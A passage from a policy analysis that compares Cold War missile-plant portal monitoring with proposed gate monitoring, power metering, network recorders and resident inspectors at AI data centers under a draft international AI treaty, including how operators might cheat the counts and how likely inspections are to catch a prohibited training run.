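New START depended more on what Russia reported. Under START, an American at the gate would have seen a missile leave even if Russia had not reported it. Without anyone at the gate, an unreported missile would go uncounted unless a satellite happened to spot it or an inspector later found it.

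### Was it a mistake to leave?

Linton Brooks, who negotiated START for the United States, thought the resident inspectors were no longer needed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying that the monitoring dated from a time when people worried about large numbers of spare missiles and launchers, and "that has proven not to be a genuine worry".

Figures from the Congressional Research Service support him. The Soviet Union had built dozens of long-range missiles a year in the 1980s, but by about 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven, or about one every eight weeks. The United States was keeping up to 30 people at the gate around the clock to count them. The slower pace also made production easier to follow by satellite. By then the United States had been counting Russia's missiles for 15 years, and any that the Soviet Union had hidden before START would have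 been ageing, probably without proper maintenance. New START set no limit on mobile missiles in storage, so an exact production count mattered less.

Both governments also considered parts of the START system too expensive and too intrusive, and wanted less interference with military operations. It is less clear how much Russia minded the unequal burden of portal monitoring. After Russian inspectors left Magna in 2001, Americans lived at the Russian missile plant in Votkinsk for another eight and a half years, with no Russians at an American plant. Russian negotiators did complain on record that sharing data from missile tests was unfair, since Russia was testing new missiles and the United States mostly was not. They could have made a similar complaint about Votkinsk.

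Critics mainly argued that notifications cannot replace an independent count. A working group wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) that "data exchanges do not verify anything," because a government that wanted to cheat would not send accurate notices. The group also argued that verification should become stricter as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would have added less than 1 percent to the 6,000 that START allowed, but more than 3 percent to New START's 1,550.

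Other critics noted that Russia itself supplied the serial numbers. If two missiles carried the same number and inspectors never saw both at once, the database would look correct. A monitor who recorded every number at the gate would have noticed the repeat.

The Heritage Foundation group also cited past violations. In 2005 the State Department reported that Russia had moved some new mobile launchers from their factory to an undeclared area more than 60 miles away. The report shows that Russia broke notification rules, but it is weak evidence for keeping monitors at Votkinsk, because they counted missiles rather than launchers and the United States discovered the violation without a post at the launcher factory.

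Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, warned in November 2009 that the United States would "lose a significant source of information" when START expired. But in 2003 he had praised the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions, for leaving out the monitoring rules of earlier agreements. The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 to 26.

The critics were right that the United States gave up its only independent count of new missiles, and Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher acknowledged that it no longer had the same oversight of Votkinsk. But the count had become less valuable. The State Department concluded in July 2010 that Russia had kept within START's central limits for the treaty's full 15 years. That finding covers the whole verification system, so it does not show how much the resident inspectors contributed.

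The reasons for leaving Votkinsk would not apply at the start of an AI agreement. The United States could rely on notices and visits partly because it had a long record of production and few new missiles to track. Inspectors at data centers would start without such a record, while chips were arriving in large numbers. If START is a guide, continuous on-site monitoring may be most useful in an agreement's early years.

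### What remained in 2026

The short visits that replaced resident inspectors have also ended. According to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026), New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end to 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped the required data exchanges. Both accounts could be right if the pandemic stopped the visits and Russia later refused to restart them.

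New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last legal right the United States and Russia had to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists said in Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026) that countries were left with national technical means, which are satellites and other remote intelligence.

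The two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an arms control podcast). When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That is a statement of intent, and there is no sign that it has brought inspectors back.

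## What a gate at a data center can check

START's monitors kept a running count of missiles as they left the plant. Inspectors at a data center's gate could keep a similar count of chips. They could also measure the flow of electricity, fibre-optic data, and people across the boundary.

### Counting chips in and out

In chip accounting, the opening count plus arrivals minus departures must equal the closing count. Inspectors at the gate can count only arrivals and departures. Someone also has to count the chips in the hall at the start and end, so inspectors who could not enter the building, like the Americans at Votkinsk, could not check whether the totals match.

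The traffic at the gate would depend mainly on how often chips break and how often the operator upgrades. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI chips often have maintenance problems or fail entirely. For example, if 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, the site would send out about 14 broken chips a day and take in 14 replacements. By comparison, the last monitors at Votkinsk had only a few missiles a year to count. At a 2 percent failure rate, five or six chips would pass each way per day, and at 10 percent, about 27. If technicians removed a whole eight-chip server for every failed chip, 14 failures would send about 110 chips through the gate.

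Upgrades would add to this. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip lasts only a few years. An operator that replaced its whole stock every four years would send out an average of 68 chips a day and receive as many, though in practice they would move in truckloads.

The following example covers 90 days, the longest interval the MIRI draft allows between updates of a state's chip register. It assumes an annual failure rate of 5 percent and no upgrades.

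| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 |
| Arrivals through the gate | + 1,200 |
| Departures through the gate | − 1,230 |
| Expected closing count | 99,970 |
| Chips found in the hall | 99,950 |
| Unaccounted for | 20 |

Twenty missing chips could be the result of theft or a clerical error. The gate logged 2,430 movements in those 90 days, and mistakes in 1 percent of them would produce about 24 discrepancies. Inspectors would therefore need a record of each chip by serial number as well as the totals, so that they could identify the missing 20 and where each was last recorded.

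Inspectors could check a random sample of chips against the register, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, rather than examine every chip in the hall. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

### How an operator could cheat the count

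The simplest way to cheat would be to declare working chips broken and ship them to a hidden site. With 5,000 failures a year, an operator could move 1,000 good chips by mislabelling one departure in five. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this in their draft treaty by counting every broken or retired chip as working until officials of the treaty's technical body certify that it has been destroyed. A false declaration then gains the operator nothing, because every departing chip must either go to another registered site or be destroyed under supervision.

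The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the technical body must approve the transfer first. An operator cannot know two weeks ahead which chips will fail, so it would probably store the broken ones and ship them in batches. At 14 failures a day, two weeks' batch would hold about 190 chips, which inspectors could check in one session.

A swap is harder to catch. The operator could remove a working chip and put a dead one with the same serial number in its place. Scher and Thiergart say that basic serial numbers would not withstand deliberate cheating. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it, or by tiny physical irregularities that nobody can copy. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear whether it would resist a state that has physical access to the chip. They estimate that a better version would take one to three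 years to develop.

Inspectors would also have to search much smaller objects than they did in the Soviet Union. At Votkinsk they could ignore any vehicle shorter than 14 metres, but an H100 fits in a backpack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, in their discussion of chip factories, that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip is for. They say that today's AI chips stand out by their large high-speed memory and specialised arithmetic circuits, but an inspector at a gate would probably have to open the box, and perhaps test the contents, to confirm either. In their draft, they ask states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as other computers, so that it is easier to verify what the chips are doing. This separation would also leave fewer ambiguous boxes at the gate.

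Inspectors at a data center need to check what enters as carefully as what leaves. INF inspectors had little reason to care what entered the plant, since the treaty restricted what came out. At a data center, an incoming crate might hold undeclared chips, or a radio transmitter that would let data bypass the monitored cables.

Harack and colleagues propose inspecting a data center intensively at first, to establish what equipment it contains, and then relying on monitoring of its gates and staff. Inspectors would return when the operator changed or replaced hardware, when the other side demanded a challenge inspection, or at random. At a site where 14 chips fail every day, replacing hardware could by itself require daily inspections, so the largest sites would need either someone permanently at the gate or an agreed schedule for repairs.

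### Why small losses matter

An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. A thousand of them, or 1 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, would perform 10^18 a second and reach the draft treaty's prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Chips missing | Share of the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power needed |
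|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016% | 2 years | 21 kilowatts |
| 100 | 0.1% | 116 days | 130 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11.6 days | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 10% | 28 hours | 13 megawatts |

The gate may be the last place where anyone can easily notice the chips, because they would be hard to find once they had left. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data center with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Scher and Thiergart add that lost or stolen AI chips have no notable physical properties and look much like other computers from a distance.

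The number of chips a site could safely lose depends heavily on the agreement's compute ceiling. 1,000 missing chips would take 116 days to exceed a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. They would take almost 32 years to exceed the 10^27 ceiling that some other proposals favour, so inspectors could ignore gaps of a few hundred chips, though better training methods would gradually reduce that margin. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, the gate has to work almost perfectly, since a leak of three chips a day adds up to 1,000 in 11 months.

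### A high rating for a narrow purpose

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of gate monitoring as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. They estimate that design and installation together would take less than two years. They list START's annex on inspections and continuous monitoring as the precedent.

All their ratings assume worldwide political commitment comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they describe as quick and preliminary.

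The rating also covers only part of what an agreement would need. They list gate monitoring as a way to locate chips, with the purpose of preventing chip theft. They say both sides might also want to monitor network traffic, which could reduce the risk of someone improperly moving model weights, but leave this out of that part of their analysis.

The high rating for keeping chips in place seems reasonable, because the methods are decades old and servers are physical objects. But a data center's existing fences, cameras and guards protect the owner from outsiders, and under a treaty the owner might also try to remove chips. The guards may let through a truck that their employer has sent, so the inspecting side would need its own cameras or people at the gate, as the Americans had at Votkinsk.

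### A missile has to leave, a training run does not

Unlike a banned missile, a prohibited training run does not have to pass through the gate as a large object, so the closing count could match the gate log even if the operator had trained a prohibited model the week before.

The finished model doesn't have to leave the data center either. The chips that trained it can also run it, and its owner can send it requests from anywhere over the uplink. Even if a gate kept the model file inside perfectly, the owner could still get most of the model's benefit.

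Scher and colleagues cite the INF gates as a precedent in the commentary on their draft, but they expect measurements of power, heat and network bandwidth at a data center's perimeter to give only clues about what the chips are doing.

### Electricity and heat

Inspectors could put meters on a site's grid connection and backup generators and compare the readings with the power the declared chips should use. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting and propose it as a way to detect undeclared chips. They put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

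This check would reveal a large hidden cluster but could easily miss a small one. A thousand extra chips would raise the site's power use by 1 percent, so inspectors would need to predict normal use to within less than 1 percent, even as the workload rose and fell with demand. Scher and Thiergart note that the comparison becomes difficult when a building mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other computers. An operator that upgraded a few thousand chips at a time would have a mix of old and new chips for years.

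It is even harder to tell from power readings whether the chips are training a model. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably identify a workload from detailed measurements taken on the equipment inside a data center, even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. An operator who wanted to hide training could alter the workload. Scher and Thiergart give the example of making training 20 percent slower so that it looks like inference, a slowdown that a determined state could accept.

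A forbidden run would also use very little of a large site's electricity. All 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, using about 360 megawatt-hours, or 0.03 percent of what the site consumes in a year at full power. If the operator spread the run over 1,000 chips for 11.6 days, the meter might show no change, because those chips would otherwise use similar amounts of power serving customers. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be much harder to miss because it would occupy the entire site for 116 days.

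More detailed readings might help, but they could also expose the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power measurements taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip running an AI model, even when the chip uses encryption designed to keep its work private. They consider it infeasible to extract data this way from aggregated readings. An operator could therefore safely share those, but they are the least informative about training.

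A thermal camera would mostly repeat what the meter shows. It could still expose a generator or cable that bypassed the meter.

Measuring electricity use is most useful for confirming that a site is switched off. The MIRI draft requires operators to power down their chips whenever inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. A cluster that draws almost no power cannot be training anything, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could probably confirm that a cluster is off from the site's power use and on-site generation, perhaps with thermal imaging. The method works poorly if the building also houses ordinary computers that have to stay on.

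### Catching the file on the cable

The best reply to the missile comparison is that the file also has to pass through a gate before its owner can use it elsewhere. Two governments that jointly controlled the data center's fibre-optic links could try to catch the file on its way out or make it unusable anywhere else.

Without such control, the file could leave in seconds. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in eight seconds. Measuring the volume of traffic would reveal such a transfer if the site normally sent out little data. But companies also move large files for legitimate reasons, and an inspector could not tell a forbidden model from a backup by volume alone.

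Harack and colleagues describe four versions of a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed:

- An air gap removes all outside connections. Couriers deliver encrypted files, and the keys travel separately.
- Network verification records all traffic at the boundary, and possibly around smaller groups of chips inside it. A cheater would then have to defeat at least two recorders.
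- A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves with keys from both sides, so neither can read it without the other.
- The fourth version combines recording with encryption.

An air gap would be impractical for a site that answers customers' requests over the internet. Recording the traffic seems more compatible with normal business. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains how inspectors might use the recordings, though it is a working draft and the design still needs laboratory testing. The inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the original data. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure room on its own premises. Computers belonging to each side then repeat the declared work and check whether they get the same output.

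If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. A result the computers cannot reproduce is harder to interpret because it might come from cheating, false records or a technical fault. The design's author warns that a cheater could blame malfunctions, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to learn the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything unusual.

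Joint encryption is meant to confine the file rather than detect it. Under one scheme from Harack and colleagues, a newly trained model leaves the site encrypted with one key from each side and goes to a data center on neutral territory. Software there checks whether the model complies with the agreement, and the inspecting side releases its key only after that check. Until then, the operator cannot use the copy that has left. Since the operator has paid for the training, it has a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly.

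### How data could still get out

The encryption scheme works best for models that the operator declares, because a state that had secretly trained a model would try to send it out disguised as something else. Customers have to be able to read the answers they receive, so Harack and colleagues accept that the digital perimeter should not encrypt them. They suggest that a cheater might hide data in the last digits of numbers or timestamps, which inspectors would normally mistake for noise. They conclude that the perimeter would significantly limit covert use of the chips but is not sufficient alone.

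A large site sends out enough ordinary traffic to hide a large file. If each of 100,000 chips generated 1,000 short pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, the site would send out 400 megabytes a second. A 100-gigabyte file hidden in 1 percent of that traffic would leave the site in about seven hours. Inspectors could lower the permitted volume, since text needs little bandwidth, but the limit would still have to rise with the number of customers. Repeating a sample of the work, as the recording design proposes, should make hidden data easier to find because altered answers would not match the repeated ones, but only if the computers can reproduce the original answers exactly.

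A recorder on the outer boundary also misses training. During a run, the chips exchange their corrections inside the hall, so the run may send almost nothing over the uplink. *A system overview* proposes placing recorders on a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips for inference. For training, the recorders would have to go on a boundary around up to the whole cluster, or on the internal networks that carry the corrections and saved copies of the model. Recording on the internal networks gives inspectors much better evidence, but it is no longer monitoring at the gate.

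Controlling the outside links is more useful against a training run spread over several sites. Chips in different buildings can train one model only if they can exchange enough data, and a strict limit on each uplink would slow or prevent this. However, better methods need less bandwidth, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training across distant data centers will become almost as efficient as training in one. An uplink limit also would not stop a 100,000-chip site from passing the ceiling, which it can do on its own in an afternoon.

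All these schemes assume that data can leave only through the monitored cables. Harack and colleagues require extensive checks that nothing inside can communicate by another route, along with controls on staff and new equipment. Even an air-gapped building might leak data by radio or sound. So someone has to inspect the interior before the other side can rely on the recorders or encryption devices at the boundary.

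### Searching people

The narrow pedestrian exits that START allowed at missile plants may be the hardest to control at a data center. Guards would have to record everyone who entered or left and search them for chips and storage devices. A metal detector or X-ray machine should find a server part or a bag of chips, but it might miss a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold the 100-gigabyte file. A search also can't detect an improved training method that someone has memorized.

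*A system overview* therefore proposes monitoring both who comes and goes and which machines they touch, which again requires watching people inside the building. Inspectors could also carry data out, so to protect the host's secrets, Scher and colleagues would forbid them to take any data or electronic storage device out of a site where they are supervising a training run.

Protecting model weights requires much stronger security than preventing chip theft, according to Scher and Thiergart. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is yet thought capable of resisting a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A host state could remove a file more easily than such an attacker, because it could send its own employees into the building.

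## What resident inspectors can check inside

Recorders and encryption devices at a data center's boundary are reliable only if someone checks the building behind them. Foreign inspectors have never done this at an AI data center. But governments already keep inspectors inside nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses, and an international agency monitors plants that handle plutonium.

### At nuclear power plants

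The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts at least two resident inspectors to each American nuclear power plant. It has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. According to the NRC, a resident's day can include visiting the control room, reading the operators' logbook, watching a test or repair of an important system, and asking employees whether they have safety concerns. Residents also check that the company has fixed problems it knows about. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends, but two people cannot cover every hour, so this is not continuous monitoring in the sense of the missile treaties.

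The NRC's regulations require plant owners to give its inspectors "unfettered access", along with the equipment and support they need. In an early report to Congress, the NRC wrote that resident inspectors worked without an escort and fetched documents themselves. American inspectors at Votkinsk, by comparison, could not enter the plant. When resident inspectors find a serious problem, they tell the operator and their managers, and the NRC decides whether to take enforcement action.

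Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with the staff might erode the inspector's objectivity. The NRC treats residents as generalists and also uses specialist inspectors. To protect objectivity, it limits residents to seven years at any plant, discourages them from attending social events with employees, and makes them disclose existing relationships.

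The worry about knowledge proved justified at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Cracked tubes had leaked boric acid onto the lid of the reactor vessel, and in March 2002 the company discovered that the acid had eaten a cavity into the lid. Only 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel remained where 165 millimetres of carbon steel normally shielded the vessel, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes the damage as the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

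GAO found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. GAO reprints a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector had seen during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. Working notes from NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) list other missed chances. For example, a senior resident saw a report about the acid, and neither the residents nor their branch chief watched the videos of the lid.

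These inspectors had access to the evidence but did not understand it. An inspector at a data center could make the same mistake with an unfamiliar cable, and the operator might have prepared an innocent explanation for it.

Residents also need support from their agency. *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) cites a survey by the NRC's Inspector General in which only about half of the residents felt they had adequate support. According to the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent. Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors, but residents would probably have fewer specialists to call on.

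### At slaughterhouses and reprocessing plants

Meat inspectors have a simpler and stronger power. Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless staff of the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, are on site. The inspectors examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. A company that kept them out would have to stop work, so it has a strong reason to let them in.

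Resident inspectors can still miss violations that happen after they have looked. In February 2008 the U.S. Department of Agriculture announced a recall of 143 million pounds of beef from the Hallmark/Westland plant in Chino, California. The Humane Society had released an undercover video of workers forcing cattle that could not stand toward slaughter. Federal inspectors worked at the plant, but some cattle had collapsed after passing inspection, and the company had not always called the inspectors back. A data center operator could similarly rewire a rack after an inspector had checked it.

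Reprocessing plants are a closer comparison, because the inspectors are international and the main concern is that the state itself might cheat. These plants dissolve used nuclear fuel to recover its plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to keep inspectors at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan whenever it was operating, supported by cameras, automatic measuring equipment and an on-site laboratory.

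Inspectors need the instruments because they cannot see how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank behind a concrete wall. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A measurement error of 1 percent would be about 80 kilograms a year, enough for about ten bombs.

Such errors have accumulated before. In 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that a gap of 206 kilograms had built up over some 25 years in the plutonium accounts of its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai. It later attributed most of the gap to poor estimates and to plutonium in the waste. There is no sign that anyone diverted the plutonium. IAEA inspectors had monitored Tokai too, but their presence could not make up for imprecise measurements.

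### A resident's rounds at a data center

The MIRI draft treaty leaves many details of inspection to unwritten annexes, but its requirements suggest what resident inspectors would do each day. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and setting up cameras immediately after an agreement, provided the host let them into the building.

The easiest task is to confirm that idle chips are off. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 42 kilowatts at full load and nothing when its breaker is open. Residents could watch the operator open the breaker, then lock and seal it and put a meter on the rack's supply. On later rounds they would check the seal and the meter. The meter has to be close to the rack because 42 kilowatts is 0.03 percent of the power a site with 100,000 H100s uses, far too little to notice at the grid connection.

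Checking the cables takes more skill. If an agreement limited the links between groups of chips to make large training runs impractical, residents would compare the cables in the hall with the declared layout. But the speed of a fibre-optic link depends on the equipment at each end, so residents can't tell much about it by looking at the cable. An operator may also be able to change a speed limit in software. Residents could check the limit most easily if the layout had no fast cable between groups.

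The groups would also have to be small. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, one of the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest would reach the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, without any illegal cable. A group of 16 chips would need two years.

With 16 chips to a group, a 100,000-chip hall would have 6,250 groups. To reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over 11 days, an operator would have to connect 63 of them. If residents examined 50 randomly chosen groups (100 servers) a day, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding an altered group on the first day and more than a 99 percent chance over the whole run.

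This calculation assumes that the residents would recognise an extra cable and that the operator could not unplug it before they arrived. Joining all 6,250 groups would cut the run to 2.8 hours, but the operator would struggle to rewire an entire hall without the residents noticing.

Residents would probably spend much of their time guarding the inspectors' own equipment. A hall with 100,000 chips has 3,125 racks of the size above, and a resident who spent one minute at each would need 52 hours to visit them all. Cameras and seals can cover the racks between rounds, but somebody has to check the seals for tampering and make sure nobody has blocked or moved the cameras.

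*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* divides such checks by how often inspectors need to make them. It recommends continuously monitoring the cables of the inspectors' recorders and using sensors to detect radio signals or sound that might carry data out of the building. To protect the operator's secrets, these sensors would send the inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would check other things by random sample, including the seals, the sensors and whether each device is the one they installed.

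Repairs give an operator a good opportunity to tamper, because a technician has an ordinary reason to open a server, unplug its cables and bring in a new part. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, a 100,000-chip site would need a repair about every 100 minutes. Residents could watch the technician, check the new part against the register, confirm that the recorder was still connected and put on a new seal. At an hour per repair, these checks would take 14 hours a day, so the residents would probably want the operator to do repairs in batches.

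Residents could also question the staff. NRC residents receive safety complaints from plant employees, and the MIRI draft calls for protected channels for whistleblowers to report violations. It also allows American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, though the researcher's own government may oversee the interview. This oversight may prevent mistreatment, but it would also discourage honest answers if that government had ordered the violation. Technicians who repair the servers may not know which programs are running on them.

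### Why a rack looks the same either way

A resident inspector looking at a running rack cannot tell whether it is training a model or answering users' requests, because in both cases the fans blow, the lights blink and the chips give off heat. The inspector can't rely on the operator's screens either, since the operator controls the software behind them.

Residents therefore need instruments to learn what the chips are doing. The most useful ones would record the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could later test whether it matched the declared work. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), considers these recorders most practical on the links between a data center and the outside world, which carry relatively little data. They would reveal the most about training on the much busier links inside, but they are hardest to use there and would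 probably have to be introduced gradually.

Resident inspectors help make the recordings trustworthy. A recorder can work perfectly and still miss traffic on a cable that nobody connected to it. Inspectors can trace the cables to look for a route around the recorder, and watch repairs to make sure that nobody creates one. They can do this without reading the operator's data.

### Article VII and the rule to switch off

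Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty lists six methods for checking how owners use their chips at declared clusters. The treaty's technical body could add others.

| Method in Article VII | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-person inspectors | Whether cables, seals and repairs match the declarations | They cannot see what running chips compute |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Who has touched which machine | They show nothing about the computation |
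| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Whether chips are busy and how much data they exchange | An operator can disguise the workload or bypass the instrument |
| Mechanisms on the chips, including remote shutdown | What a chip is running, or whether it can run at all | Owners can probably defeat today's versions |
| The operator's declarations of its workloads | What the operator claims to have run | The operator can lie or leave work out |
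| Rerunning declared workloads | Whether the declared work gives the recorded result | It needs a trustworthy record of the original work |

Besides slowing the links between chips, the technical body could also limit how many operations the chips perform each second, how fast they access memory, or the numerical precision of their arithmetic. Each limit would make some kinds of work impractical, so inspectors would have fewer possibilities to rule out. The draft allows less physical access at sites that matter to national security.

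If the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. In-person inspectors or another approved method must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. Inspectors may be unable to tell what the chips are computing, but they can use a breaker and a meter to check that the chips are off. The rule also gives the operator a reason to cooperate, since an operator that refuses a recorder or a wiring limit could lose the use of its chips.

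The rule is much stronger than anything at Votkinsk, where the inspectors could only photograph and object while Soviet officials moved the railcars. But it would be slow in an emergency, because the technical body makes the decision, not the resident inspectors. A hall with 100,000 chips can pass 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, possibly before the technical body has met. The rule would be safer if the chips had to stay off until the technical body accepted the arrangements for checking them.

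Article IV lets American and Chinese inspectors on site veto only the training runs that the operator declares. Before a run, the operator must hand over the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. The inspectors check that the code uses only approved techniques, and either country's inspectors can refuse permission. During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. This resembles the meat inspectors' power, but an operator planning a forbidden run would not declare it.

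Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Better models would make the inspectors' job harder, because inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for during inference.

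### People or remote devices

Scher and colleagues base their view that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring on a general judgement about security, not on tests of any particular device. Work on verification hardware in 2026 mostly supports that judgement but also suggests a different role for the inspectors.

Some chips can already be checked remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a chip can prove to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing, a related technology, can verify which code is running in a protected part of the chip. In principle, this could show resident inspectors what a chip is running, which they cannot tell by looking at it.

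But rival governments would have little reason to trust these proofs. A Chinese inspector, for example, would have to believe that an American chip was accurately reporting what an American company was doing with it. *A system overview* assumes that neither side will trust a commercial supplier to resist a foreign government, or even the supplier's own. The design therefore has each side trust only chips it made itself.

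Instead, it puts separate recorders on the cables of existing data centers. Several simple devices from different suppliers would record the same traffic, and inspectors would compare the results. The recorders could use components already on the market, so the design aims for installation in weeks or months, without waiting for new chips. It also aims to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and because the system would have to screen millions of workloads a day, too many for even a large team of residents to check by hand.

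The recorders would still need protection from tampering. The overview assumes that physical monitoring will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and it doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that can fully protect itself against a highly capable state. This is a stronger claim than Scher and colleagues make, since they hope that remote monitoring can eventually take over. Even so, inspectors may not need to live at the site, because the overview would accept cameras and sensors for some of the guarding.

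The overview also argues that the devices need not be perfect. Following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, it reasons that a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. If a check had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation each day, the chance would rise to 96 percent over 30 days. That calculation treats each day as an independent test, but the overview acknowledges that a state could rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment until it worked reliably. An attack that fooled the recorder on the first day would then probably fool it on the thirtieth, so the chance of detection would not rise as calculated. Random physical checks by people would help because they could expose an attack that the recorder missed.

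The agreement between these two sources is weaker evidence than it may seem, because MIRI published the draft treaty and also hosts *A system overview*, whose author thanks Aaron Scher for feedback. Both sources also describe designs rather than working systems.

The field is also very small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a Berkeley workshop on AI treaty verification that about 40 people attended. They mostly agreed on an initial design using devices that sit outside the chips and could be added to existing data centers, but Cankaya writes that technical demonstrations are still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), amodo, a developer of such tools, says it still needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most.

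Harack and colleagues think verification of AI training and use at data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort to build and install the hardware. They also call for a separate data center that both sides have verified.

Until that equipment exists, resident inspectors could confirm that chips were off, enforce wiring limits and watch repairs, but they could not reliably identify what a fully connected cluster was computing. Before trusting the equipment, China would also have to test it or help build it, and Cankaya reports that mainland China has essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification.

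## Permanent presence compared with periodic visits

To catch a prohibited training run in progress, an inspector must be at the site during the run and recognise it. Permanent presence mainly helps with the first requirement. Its advantage over periodic visits depends on how long the run lasts and how often inspectors would otherwise visit.

### The chance of arriving during a run

Suppose a run lasts d days and an inspector makes a brief visit every T days. If the operator starts the run without regard to the schedule, the chance that a visit falls during it is d/T, or 100 percent once the run is longer than the interval. If the visits come at random moments, averaging one every T days, the chance is 1 − e^(−d/T). The two chances are nearly equal when the run is much shorter than T. For longer runs, random visits are somewhat less likely to fall during the run, because they sometimes leave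 long gaps.

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. The three middle columns assume evenly spaced visits.

| Size of run | Time needed | Quarterly visits | Monthly visits | Weekly visits | Random visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 0.13% | 0.38% | 1.7% | About 7,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 1.3% | 3.8% | 17% | About 730 |
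| 10^26 FLOP | 11.6 days | 13% | 38% | 100% | About 73 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | About 7 |

An inspector who visits quarterly would be present during about one in 800 runs of 10^24 FLOP and one in eight runs of 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who visits weekly would be present during every run of 10^26 FLOP. Seven or eight randomly timed visits a year would do almost as well as a resident inspector for runs of 10^27 FLOP, but it would take about 20 visits a day to match a resident for runs of 10^24 FLOP.

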